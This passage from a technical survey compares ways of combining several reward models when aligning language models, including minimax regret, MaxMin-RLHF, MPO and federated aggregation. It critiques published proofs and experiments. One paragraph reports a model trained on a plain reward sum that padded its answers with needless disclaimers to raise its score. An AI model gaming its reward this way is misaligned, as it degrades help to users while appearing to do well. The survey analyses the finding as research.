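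Suppose some users read no English, and the four English responses score 0.05, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10 for them. Each of these is now that response's lowest score, so the worst-case rule chooses D, because it scores 0.04 higher than the next-best response among users whom none of the responses helps. These users' regret is at most 0.05 for any response, so minimax regret still chooses C.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet test the charge in language-model training in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They start from one learned reward model and suppose that, for each prompt, the true scores may differ from the learned ones by a total of up to $\delta$ across all responses. Consider two responses with learned scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and let $\delta=1$. A policy that maximizes its worst-case value splits its probability evenly,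 because the most damaging error lowers the score of whichever response the policy favours by 1, which outweighs the first response's learned advantage of 0.4. The policy that minimizes worst-case regret gives the first response 70% and the second 30%. It must guard against missing a good response as well as against choosing a bad one, so the learned ranking still affects how it divides its probability.

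In the experiments, a separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. The best version of the regret method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for Group Relative Policy Optimization and 1.20 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), two standard algorithms with no such hedge. Training for the worst-case value reached only 0.79. This is good evidence that worst-case training can greatly reduce quality, but the experiments dealt with uncertainty about errors in one reward model, and the result may not carry over to users whose priorities differ.

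Defenders of the worst-case rule can reasonably reply that part of its conservatism comes from the uncertainty set, and that a developer can reduce it by excluding implausible users. They can also point out that regret only compares a response with the available candidates, so a response can have zero regret and still be dangerous if every candidate is dangerous. Where a mistake could do serious and irreversible harm, the developer may reasonably care more about how safe the response is than about how close it comes to the best candidate.

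The statistician Leonard Savage described minimax regret in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), although Regan and Boutilier remark that he suggested the rule without endorsing it. Boutilier and his co-authors revived it for cases where a system has only partial knowledge of someone's preferences, largely because it helps the system decide what to ask next. If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of $\delta$, no other policy beats it by more than $\delta$, whichever reward function in the set is correct. In small simulated decision problems, Regan and Boutilier's minimax-regret policies came much closer to the true optimum than worst-case policies did. Hyafil and Boutilier consider regret the most natural criterion when no probabilities are available.

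The guarantee applies only to the options that were compared. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes in an appendix on minimax regret that a regret bound for one set of options does not generally transfer to another. Even a response that nobody selects can change the outcome. Removing D from the four candidates lowers the best available harmlessness score from 0.60 to 0.45 and A's largest regret from 0.30 to 0.15, so A replaces C as the minimax-regret choice. If the original four are instead joined by a bare refusal that scores 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.95 for harmlessness, B replaces C. The worst-case rule chooses B in all three cases. In best-of-K, the candidates are a random sample, so under minimax regret the choice between two responses can depend on what else the model generated.

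### When the scores have no common scale

All these calculations assume that the two reward models share a scale, which pairwise comparisons do not provide. If a developer added 0.3 to every harmlessness score, no predicted comparison would change, but the lowest scores of A, B, C and D would become 0.60, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.20, and the worst-case choice would move from B to C. Adding 0.5 instead would make it A, and subtracting 0.3 would make it D.

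The same shift doesn't change regret, because it raises the scores of the chosen response and the best alternative equally. This is true even if the shift varies from prompt to prompt, as it can in a reward model trained only on comparisons. Minimax regret therefore still chooses C, and the average rule still chooses A.

Regret depends on the units. If the developer halves every harmlessness score, A's largest regret is 0.15 and C's is 0.20, so the choice moves to A. The table shows how each rule responds to several changes.

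| Change | Average | Worst case | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Add 0.3 to harmlessness | A | C | C |
| Halve harmlessness | A | B | A |
| Triple harmlessness | D | A | B |
| Rescale each criterion to run from 0 to 1 | C | B | B |

Tripling the harmlessness scores gives safety more importance under the average rule but less under the worst-case rule. Each response's harmlessness score is then at least as high as its helpfulness score, so the worst-case rule compares the responses only on helpfulness and selects A, the most helpful one.

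Economists distinguish between comparing levels and comparing differences. The worst-case rule requires comparing levels, such as whether 0.45 for harmlessness is worse than 0.50 for helpfulness. The average and regret rules require comparing differences, such as whether losing 0.20 of harmlessness matters as much as losing 0.20 of helpfulness. Regret therefore doesn't require the two scores to have a common zero point, but it still requires a common unit.

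In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 1 always means that about 73% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring response. This unit measures how consistently annotators agree, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. If 95% of annotators find one response slightly more polite than another, the politeness gap is about 2.9. If only 70% notice that one response is more dangerous, the safety gap is about 0.85. Treating the units as equal would make the slight difference in politeness count more than three times as much as the difference in safety.

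*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used to pick the best response only needs to rank responses correctly, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter when there is a single criterion. With several criteria, stretching each scale differently can change the choice under all three rules, even though the order of responses on every criterion stays the same.

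Developers therefore normalize the scores before combining them, and each way of doing so assumes something about what users value. Rescaling each criterion to run from 0 to 1 assumes that the gap between the worst and best candidate matters equally on every criterion. In the example, the harmlessness scores span 0.3 and the helpfulness scores span 0.7, so rescaling more than doubles the relative importance of harmlessness. After rescaling, the best score on every criterion is 1, so regret is 1 minus the score and the worst-case and regret rules agree. Dividing by the standard deviation assumes that a typical difference on one criterion matters as much as a typical difference on another. If the responses hardly differ in safety, either method magnifies differences that may be accidental.

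A third approach uses a reference response to set the zero point. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) subtract the score of a response they consider good enough for the same prompt, which removes any prompt-specific shift. Their reference for harmlessness is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". A refusal would be a poor standard for helpfulness, so there they estimate the 85th percentile of 64 sampled responses. A worst-case rule applied to the shifted scores would then treat the safety of a stock refusal as equivalent to 85th-percentile helpfulness. This equivalence is easier to debate than an arbitrary zero, but it is still a value judgement, and subtraction doesn't change the units.

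### Minimum levels in place of weights

Satisficing avoids comparing criteria with one another. It discards responses below a harmlessness threshold and ranks the rest by helpfulness. If the developer shifts or stretches the harmlessness scale and adjusts the threshold to match, the chosen response stays the same. However, it is difficult to find a meaningful threshold.

Chehade and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, tried to find a reward score high enough for a response to count as harmless. They sampled responses from Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and scored them with a harmlessness reward model whose outputs ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then classified more than 90% of the responses scoring above −12 as harmless. The researchers took this as a sign that pushing the score much higher brings little benefit.

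Their method, SITAlign, applies thresholds while the model writes, without changing its parameters. At each step it considers ten possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token $z$ it estimates $Q_i(s,z)$, the score on criterion $i$ that a finished response would receive if the text so far, $s$, continued with $z$. It then draws the next token from

$$\pi(z\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{BL}}(z\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta_1}\sum_i \lambda_i\,Q_i(s,z)\Big),$$

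where $\pi_{\text{BL}}$ is the baseline model and $\beta_1$ controls how closely the method follows it. The primary criterion has $\lambda_1=1$. Each other $\lambda_i$ is a price for falling short of a threshold. It is zero when the text is comfortably above that threshold and rises when the requirement starts to bind. Exact prices would take too long to compute at every step, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation.

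The experiments paired helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humour, and summary quality with faithfulness to the source, using three models with about 7 billion parameters. Chehade and colleagues set the thresholds so that GPT-4 rated the output at least as good as the baseline's on the secondary criterion for half the prompts. The resulting thresholds were −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour. They compared SITAlign with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which combines the criteria in a weighted sum. SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's when the secondary criterion was harmlessness and about 10% higher when it was humour.

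MOD did better on the secondary criteria, which complicates the comparison. For any given constraint weights, SITAlign also follows a weighted sum, so MOD might have closed some of the gap by putting more weight on helpfulness. A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same level of harmlessness. When Chehade and colleagues raised the threshold, the harmlessness win rate rose slightly and then levelled off while helpfulness fell, which supports their claim that the extra harmlessness score was not worth much.

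An individual response can still fall below SITAlign's thresholds, because the method constrains the expected score over possible next tokens, and both the Lagrange multipliers and the expected scores are estimates. A harmlessness win-or-tie rate of 50% is measured relative to the baseline, so it is little evidence of absolute safety. Using a threshold of −12 for every prompt assumes that the reward model's zero point is the same across prompts. The method removes the need to know each user's weights only if users can agree on what is acceptable.

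### Rewards with diminishing returns

A strict threshold gives no credit for exceeding it and does not distinguish a near miss from a disaster. A concave transformation is more gradual. It bends each reward scale so that an improvement counts for more when the score is low than when it is already high. Economists often use a family of such curves,

$$U_\gamma(r)=\frac{r^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma},\qquad U_1(r)=\ln r,$$

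where a larger $\gamma$ bends the scale more sharply. Applying the curve to each score in the tablet example and adding the results selects A at $\gamma=0$, C at $\gamma=1$ and B at $\gamma=5$. The sum moves from the average rule towards the worst-case rule as $\gamma$ grows. Entropic risk, an exponentially weighted average, moves between the same two extremes.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, add a threshold $\tau$ and a separate penalty $\beta$ for scores below it. They call the result the Inada Reward Transformation, after a set of conditions on utility functions in economics:

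$$\mathrm{IRT}(r)=\begin{cases}U_\gamma(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r>\tau,\\[2pt] \beta\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

They argue that a plain sum lets several mildly good scores outweigh one very bad score, and that it rewards further gains on a criterion that is already satisfactory. In their main experiment they transformed only the harmlessness reward, with $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\tau=0$, and added the helpfulness reward unchanged. For example, a response that scores −1 on harmlessness and 3 on helpfulness has the same plain sum, 2, as a response that scores 1 on both. After the transformation, the first response totals 1 and the second about 1.69, so the balanced response scores higher.

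The experiment used Gemma 2B, with a larger Gemma model as the judge. On harmlessness, the model trained with the transformed reward won about 34% of comparisons against a model trained on the plain sum, lost about 11% and tied 55%, which is a 75% win rate excluding ties. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that were not ties. The plain-sum model had learned to raise its scores by padding its answers with disclaimers and friendly stock phrases, including a medical disclaimer on a question about hot dog toppings.

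The result depends heavily on the settings. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues reduced the penalty $\beta$ from 2 to 1 and kept the logarithm, the helpfulness win rate fell from 52% to 7% because the model became evasive. When they kept the penalty and removed the logarithm, the win rates were 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness, not far from the original balance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the steeper penalty for low scores. The researchers chose the settings with a small grid search and leave open whether the gains would persist in larger models.

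Bending a scale also brings back the zero-point problem, because the ranking again depends on where zero is set. At $\gamma=1$, adding the transformed scores ranks responses in the same order as multiplying the original ones, and C beats A with a product of 0.28 to 0.27. After adding 0.3 to every harmlessness score, A wins by 0.54 to 0.49. A threshold of $\tau=0$ has no fixed meaning for a reward model trained only on comparisons, unless something else ties its zero to an acceptable response.

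Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use their reference responses for this purpose. They call a response good on a criterion if an annotator would prefer it to the reference, and set its reward on that criterion to $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, the logarithm of the probability of that preference. The sum of these rewards is the log-probability that the response is good on every criterion, if the judgements are independent given the prompt and response. A response with a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two criteria then has an 81% chance of being good on both. A response with chances of 45% and 99% has only about a 45% chance, even though both responses have the same total reward before the transformation.

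In their experiments, training on the transformed sum improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than training on the raw sum, at every tested distance from the reference model. These models were also small, and the reward models had only 220 million parameters. The independence assumption is also doubtful for an answer like A, because the same detail that makes the instructions useful makes them dangerous to someone who has misread the label.

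## Training one model against several reward models

A developer who wants the model itself to be the hedge has to turn one of these rules into a training objective. MaxMin-RLHF applies the worst-case rule to groups of users. If group $u$ has the reward function $r_u$, the method looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

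The expectation is the group's average reward over all prompts, so a good answer to one prompt can make up for a bad answer to another. Comparing these averages between groups requires reward models with a common zero point, which preference comparisons alone don't provide.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The method starts from comparisons that record which user made each choice but not which group the user belongs to. The developer chooses the number of groups and gives each group a reward model. Training then alternates between assigning users to groups and refitting the reward models, using a version of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure.

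The algorithm assigns each user to the cluster whose reward model gives the largest product of Bradley-Terry probabilities for the user's choices. It then refits each reward model on the comparisons of the users in its cluster, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

Suppose a user has made three choices. One cluster's reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for a product of about 0.34, and another's gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, for a product of about 0.23. Hard assignment puts the user in the first cluster and uses all three comparisons to fit its reward model. If the two clusters were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs to the first is only about 60%, and hard assignment ignores this uncertainty. Ignoring it matters less for users who have made many choices.

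Once the reward models are ready, Chakraborty and colleagues train the policy with PPO. At each iteration they estimate the policy's average score under every reward model, find the group with the lowest average, and update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the usual KL penalty. If two groups average 0.52 and 0.61, the next update uses only the reward model of the group at 0.52. If that update moves the averages to 0.63 and 0.58, the one after it uses only the other group's model. (GR-DPO also favours badly served groups, but without separate reward models.)

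### The gap left by a single reward model

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be group $u$'s average reward under a policy minus the KL penalty, and let $\pi_u^*$ be the policy that maximizes it, which is the model a developer would train if group $u$ were the only users. The alignment gap for the group is

$$\mathrm{Gap}_u(\pi)=F_u(\pi_u^*)-F_u(\pi).$$

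Their theorem states that when $\pi$ comes from a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons,

$$\mathrm{Gap}_u(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{D^2}.$$

The two terms that describe the users are $\eta(u)$, the share of the feedback that comes from group $u$, and $\epsilon$, the distinctiveness of that group's preferences. Distinctiveness is based on total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical preferences to 1 for completely different ones. $\epsilon$ is the distance between group $u$ and some other group $j$, minus the largest distance between $j$ and any group apart from $u$. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them. The bound applies only when $\epsilon$ is positive.

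The theorem assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the response. $D$ is an upper limit on the length of the feature vector, and $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is close to zero when some features are nearly redundant. $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. $L_\pi$ equals $1/c$, where $c$ is a lower bound on the probability that the policies assign to any response.

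The formula gives a larger gap for an unusual group that supplies little of the feedback, which is plausible. But it is almost no help in estimating the size of the gap in practice, because $c$ is tiny for a language model. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of $10^{-100}$, and many possible responses are far less likely. $L_\pi$ is therefore enormous, and the guaranteed gap is close to zero.

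The proof also has errors. It first shows that the parameters of the pooled reward model differ from the group's own by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))/4D$. A later inequality needs the square of this difference, but the proof squares only the $4D$. Since $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ is at most 1, squaring it as well gives a smaller bound than the published one. With $\epsilon=0.3$ and $\eta(u)=0.1$, the squared factor is 0.073, whereas the proof uses 0.27. Another step treats any difference between two reward functions as a difference between the policies they produce. Because this step omits the normalizing term $\log Z(x)$, it wrongly implies that two reward functions differing by a constant produce different policies. Measuring each feature relative to its average for the prompt would repair this step.

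A simpler argument gives the gap exactly. As shown earlier, the KL-regularized objective is a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the optimal one. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Gap}_u(\pi)=\beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_u^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The gap is zero only when the policy gives the same probabilities as the one made for group $u$. Any shared policy, whether it comes from a single reward model or from MaxMin-RLHF, therefore leaves a gap for every group whose ideal policy differs from it. If two groups have different ideal policies, no single policy can match both. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a worst-case policy closes the gap or even narrows it.

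In one example, a prompt has two responses that the reference model gives with equal probability. The majority group scores the first response 1 and the second −1, the minority group does the reverse, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Policy | Probability of the majority's favourite | Gap for the majority | Gap for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, 90% majority feedback | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.24 |
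| Single reward model, equal feedback | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Worst-case policy | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The worst-case policy cuts the minority's gap by about two thirds and greatly increases the majority's. It is the same as the reference model, because any move away from even odds would hurt one of the groups. A single reward model trained on equal amounts of feedback from each group produces the same policy. In this case the unequal feedback caused the damage, and the developer could have fixed it by reweighting the comparisons. Training against several reward models helps more when one response can provide the different things the groups want.

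### Experiments with simulated users

A small experiment tested such a case by having GPT-2 continue film reviews. The majority group, which made up 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied its choices. The minority group made up the other 20% and always preferred the shorter review. These preferences are compatible, since a review can be both positive and short. With a single reward model, the policy wrote very positive reviews but made them longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and concise.

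The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of user groups. In the first pair, P1, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. In P2, one group wanted concise answers and the other very informative ones. In P3, one group wanted friendly, funny answers and the other unfriendly ones. To simulate each user, GPT-4 was instructed to choose between responses according to one of these preferences.

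Chakraborty and colleagues first varied the ratio of users in the training data and measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices in P1.

| User ratio | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

At 10:1, the reward model ranked more than half of the minority's pairs wrongly, so optimizing against it would tend to push the policy away from what the minority wanted. The imbalance raised ranking accuracy by about 5 percentage points for the majority and lowered it by 28 for the minority. Most of the minority's drop had already happened at 2:1.

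The clustering step then used the choices of 60 training users, 30 from each group, to work out who belonged to which group, and by the fourth iteration it had placed every user correctly. This was an easy test because everyone in a group followed the same instruction. The survey studies above found that real people with similar backgrounds disagree much more. With real users, the developer would also have to guess how many groups there are.

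The finished policies answered 50 test prompts, and GPT-4 compared each answer with one from the original Tulu2-7B, once from each group's point of view. The table gives the win rates, with the majority group first in each pair.

| Training | P1: simple / expert | P2: concise / informative | P3: friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50% / 60.00% | 54.50% / 56.00% | 57.78% / 55.56% |
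| Single reward model, 1:1 | 56.00% / 51.97% | 53.73% / 54.00% | 55.85% / 52.62% |
| Single reward model, 10:1 | 55.11% / 45.08% | 53.96% / 45.98% | 56.00% / 45.00% |

The policies from the 10:1 data did worse than the original model for the minority in all three pairs, while MaxMin-RLHF did better than the original for everyone. But the paper describes a clustering experiment that used equal numbers of users from each group, and it gives no clustering results for the skewed data. If MaxMin-RLHF had the balanced data, the 10:1 comparison combines the effect of the method with the effect of better data. The single reward model trained on balanced data is then the fairer baseline, and MaxMin-RLHF's advantage shrinks to 8 points for the expert group and between 0.8 and 3 points for the other five.

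Differences of that size are hard to tell from chance with 50 prompts. If each prompt gives one independent verdict, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the paper gives no error bars. However, MaxMin-RLHF beat the single reward model for the second group in all twelve comparisons, covering every ratio in all three pairs, although the comparisons share prompts and a judge.

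The two groups' win rates add up to 117.5%. If simple and expert answers were exact opposites, they would add up to 100%, because every win for one group would be a loss for the other. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from qualities that GPT-4 rewarded under either instruction. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the model saw the group's instruction while writing its answers. If it did, the test partly measured how well the model follows instructions, and the user's preferences weren't unknown.

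### Mixing finished policies

MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models and a reinforcement learning run that switches between them. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) proposes Mixing Preference Optimization, which takes less compute if developers have already trained a separate policy for each preference. It combines those policies without further reinforcement learning.

They begin with the zero-point problem. If one reward model gives lower scores than the others to every response, the minimum always picks it out and the other preferences have no influence. To prevent this, they subtract a prompt-specific amount from each reward:

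$$\tilde r_k(x,y)=r_k(x,y)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{r_k(x,y')}{\beta}\Big)\Big]=\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the optimal policy for reward $k$ alone. The second equality follows from the formula for that policy. It means the finished policies already contain the normalized rewards, so a developer who trained them with DPO never needs an explicit reward model.

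Wang, Gui and colleagues then apply the worst-case rule to the normalized rewards. Substituting them into the MaxMin-RLHF objective gives

$$\min_k\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r_k\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\max_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k),$$

with the divergences averaged over prompts. By the exact formula above, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$ is the alignment gap for preference $k$. MPO therefore looks for the policy whose largest gap is smallest. Although its creators present it as a worst-case method, the normalization turns it into a form of minimax regret that measures each group's loss against the best policy for that group. This is the quantity in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem, which MaxMin-RLHF itself doesn't minimize. The units of the reward models still matter, because doubling a reward makes its policy more extreme.

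The best mixture has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_{k}\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k},\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0,\quad\sum_k\lambda_k=1.$$

A weighted product favours responses that are reasonably likely under all the policies. Suppose a policy trained for helpfulness answers the question about the tablets with A 70% of the time, C 25% and D 5%, while a policy trained for harmlessness gives A 5%, C 25% and D 70%. Choosing one of the two policies at random would produce C 25% of the time. The weighted product with equal weights produces C 40% of the time and A and D 30% each, because only C has a substantial probability under both policies.

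The remaining task is to find the weights $\lambda$ that minimize the average over prompts of $\log\sum_y\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}$, which measures how much the policies overlap. MPO starts with equal weights. It repeatedly samples a prompt and several responses from the reference model, estimates how the overlap changes with each weight, and multiplies each weight by a factor chosen to lower the overlap. Each step changes only a handful of numbers, so it takes much less computation than an update to the language model. (The published pseudocode omits a division by the reference model's probability that the paper's formula requires.) Under some technical assumptions, the error in the overlap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, down to a floor that depends on how many responses the algorithm samples per prompt.

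A pilot experiment with Llama 3.2 3B repeated the task of writing positive and concise film reviews. The weight on the sentiment policy settled at 0.386, and the resulting mixture had a better worst-case objective than mixtures with six other weights between 0 and 1. The main experiment mixed helpful, harmless and humorous versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. It compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF and Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of the three models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the answers against those of the reference model, and the win rates exclude ties.

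| Method | KL penalty $\beta$ | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | 0.1 | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 46.3% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.1 | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 44.6% |
| Reward Soups | 0.1 | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 44.8% |
| MPO | 0.5 | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 53.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.5 | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| Reward Soups | 0.5 | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

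MPO has the highest minimum at both settings. But with the weaker penalty, all three methods made the model less helpful than the reference model it started from, and MPO's lead over Reward Soups is only 1.5 points. The result at $\beta=0.5$ is more convincing because only MPO beat the reference model on all three criteria. MaxMin-RLHF used three publicly available reward models, while MPO used policies trained directly on preference data, so the quality of the reward signals may explain part of the difference between them.

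At $\beta=0.1$, MPO gave the humorous policy a weight close to zero. In theory, this means the mixture of the harmless and helpful policies is already closer to the humorous policy than to either of those two. Wang, Gui and colleagues explain that the harmless policy already scored well on the humour reward. Yet in the GPT evaluation of humour, the harmless policy won only 46.3% of comparisons and the helpful policy won 39.1%, while their mixture won 54.1%. This gap is large and may mean the judges are unreliable, although a mixture can differ from the policies it combines. The researchers also warn that such evaluations are sensitive to the wording of the judge's prompt.

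MPO shifts some computation and memory use from training to deployment, because the developer has to keep several policies in memory and run every policy that has a positive weight for each response. The formula applies to complete responses, so mixing the policies' probabilities one token at a time, which is the easy way to generate text, only approximates it. Adding a criterion requires another policy and a new search for the weights. MPO also assumes that the developer knows which preference each comparison expresses, so it does not replace MaxMin-RLHF's clustering step.

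### When the minimum gives too little guidance

A policy update that uses only one group's reward ignores the information in the other groups' reward models. In the extreme case, one group scores every response the policy writes at 0.05, like the users earlier who read no English. The minimum reward across groups is then 0.05 whatever the policy does, so it provides no training signal. The KL penalty then pulls the policy back towards the reference model, even if a different policy could serve every other group better.

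Studies of federated training, in which each group keeps its preference data on its own computers, have compared the minimum with other ways of combining rewards. A central server holds the language model and sends its answers to the groups, each group returns a score, and the server combines the scores into one reward for PPO. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tested the average, the minimum, the maximum and a new adaptive rule. The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's international opinion surveys, with each country as one group. The model had to predict how people would answer each question, either by giving a probability for each option or by ranking the options. A small model called PluralLLM estimated each country's answers and supplied the scores.

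The federated minimum is stricter than MaxMin-RLHF's because it applies to each question separately. Suppose policy P scores 0.9 for one country and 0.3 for another on the first question, and the reverse on the second, while policy Q scores 0.5 for both countries on both questions. MaxMin-RLHF uses the lower of the two countries' averages, which ranks P above Q, 0.6 to 0.5. The federated minimum uses the lower score on each question, which ranks Q above P, 0.5 to 0.3. A poor result for the federated minimum is therefore only indirect evidence about MaxMin-RLHF.

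The adaptive rule keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's past rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives group $g$ the weight

$$\alpha_g=\frac{\exp\big((1-h_g)/T\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big((1-h_{g'})/T\big)},\qquad T=0.1.$$

Two groups with running averages of 0.8 and 0.7 get weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. A badly served group has more influence, but no group's weight falls to zero. The rule then combines the current rewards as $\log\big(\tfrac1N\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$. This adapts a formula by Park and colleagues in which negative exponents move the result towards the minimum and positive ones towards the maximum. The exponents here are positive but small, so the result is close to an ordinary weighted average in which the weights protect badly served groups. When a fairness index shows that the groups' rewards are already similar, the server uses the plain average instead.

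The differences between the rules were small. On the ranking task, the researchers scored each ranking with a Borda measure, which gives more credit for getting the top positions right. When they also trained on this score, they got the following results.

| Rule | Average score | Score for the worst-off country |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
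| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for the worst-off country, but the results table lists 0.61 as the average score. Training on the minimum produced the lowest minimum, though only by 0.01. When the model predicted probabilities, most results for the adaptive rule and the plain average were nearly identical. One likely reason is that the adaptive rule switches to the average once the fairness index reaches 0.9, and the model's index was already at least 0.97 on two of the measures before PPO began.

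*APPA* (Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment; Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) raised the threshold to 0.99 and added two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 0.6B. It also tested the rule on a second set of surveys, with groups defined by traits such as religion, income and party within the United States. On the international surveys, APPA had the highest average and the highest score for the worst-off country with all three models. With Gemma-2-2B, it reached 0.861 on average and 0.843 for the worst-off country when predicting probabilities. Its largest improvement over plain averaging for the worst-off group was 28%.

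Results on the American surveys were more mixed. With Llama 3.2 3B on the ranking task, APPA averaged 0.499 against 0.434 for the minimum, but scored slightly lower for the worst-off group, 0.285 against 0.294. With Qwen3 0.6B on the probability task, the minimum averaged 0.823 against 0.780 for APPA. The researchers suggest that the smallest model responded too weakly to the reward for the adaptive weights to make much difference.

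Srewa and colleagues warn that learning from the minimum can stall once the worst-off group has improved. They give this as a reason for the adaptive weights, but they don't measure how often learning stalls, and the lower scores could have other causes. For example, the minimum of several noisy scores is biased downwards, and updates can be inconsistent when the target changes from one question to the next.

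These studies support keeping every group's reward in the update, at least for predicting survey answers. That task is much narrower than answering a medical question, because the output is a short list of numbers or letters and the correct answer for each group is a known distribution, or PluralLLM's estimate of one. The fairness index measures only whether groups get similar scores, so a model that scores only 0.2 for every group has a perfect index.

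### Errors in the average user's reward

All of these methods treat the groups' reward functions as different but correct. Wang, Liu and Blanchet's 2026 regret method is also a form of robust training and starts from a population of users who each have their own reward function, but it protects against a different problem.

The uncertainty set in their method contains every probability distribution over reward functions whose Wasserstein distance from the learned reward model is at most $\delta$ for every prompt. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Because the method judges a policy by the average reward over users, it ignores how widely users differ, as the average rule does. For example, it treats two equally large groups that score a response 1 and −1 the same as a population in which everyone scores it 0. The uncertainty set therefore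 reduces to all average rewards within a distance $\delta$ of the learned ones, so the method hedges against a bad estimate of that average but not against meeting an unusual user.

With the total-error version of the distance, the best policy for a single prompt has an explicit form. Sort the learned rewards so that $\hat r_1$ is the highest. There is then a threshold $t^*$ such that

$$\pi_i=\frac{\max(\hat r_i-t^*,\,0)}{\delta}\quad\text{for } i\ge 2,\qquad \pi_1=1-\sum_{i\ge 2}\pi_i.$$

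Every response above the threshold gets some probability, and the top response gets the rest. The threshold falls as $\delta$ grows. If a reward model for average users scores the four responses about the tablets by their helpfulness (0.90, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.20), the policy changes as follows.

| Error budget $\delta$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
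| 1 | 53% | 13% | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 41% | 21% | 31% | 6% |

With a small budget, the policy always sends A, the response the reward model scores highest. As the budget grows, the policy adds the other responses in descending order of score, and with a very large budget it sends all of them with nearly equal probability.

A language model has too many possible responses to list them this way, so Wang, Liu and Blanchet sample a group of responses to each prompt. They add a bonus to the reward of responses that score well but that the current policy rarely produces, then make an ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization update. They increase the error budget as the policy moves away from the reference model, because the reward model becomes less reliable on unfamiliar text. The KL divergence sets the size of this budget and is not a separate penalty.

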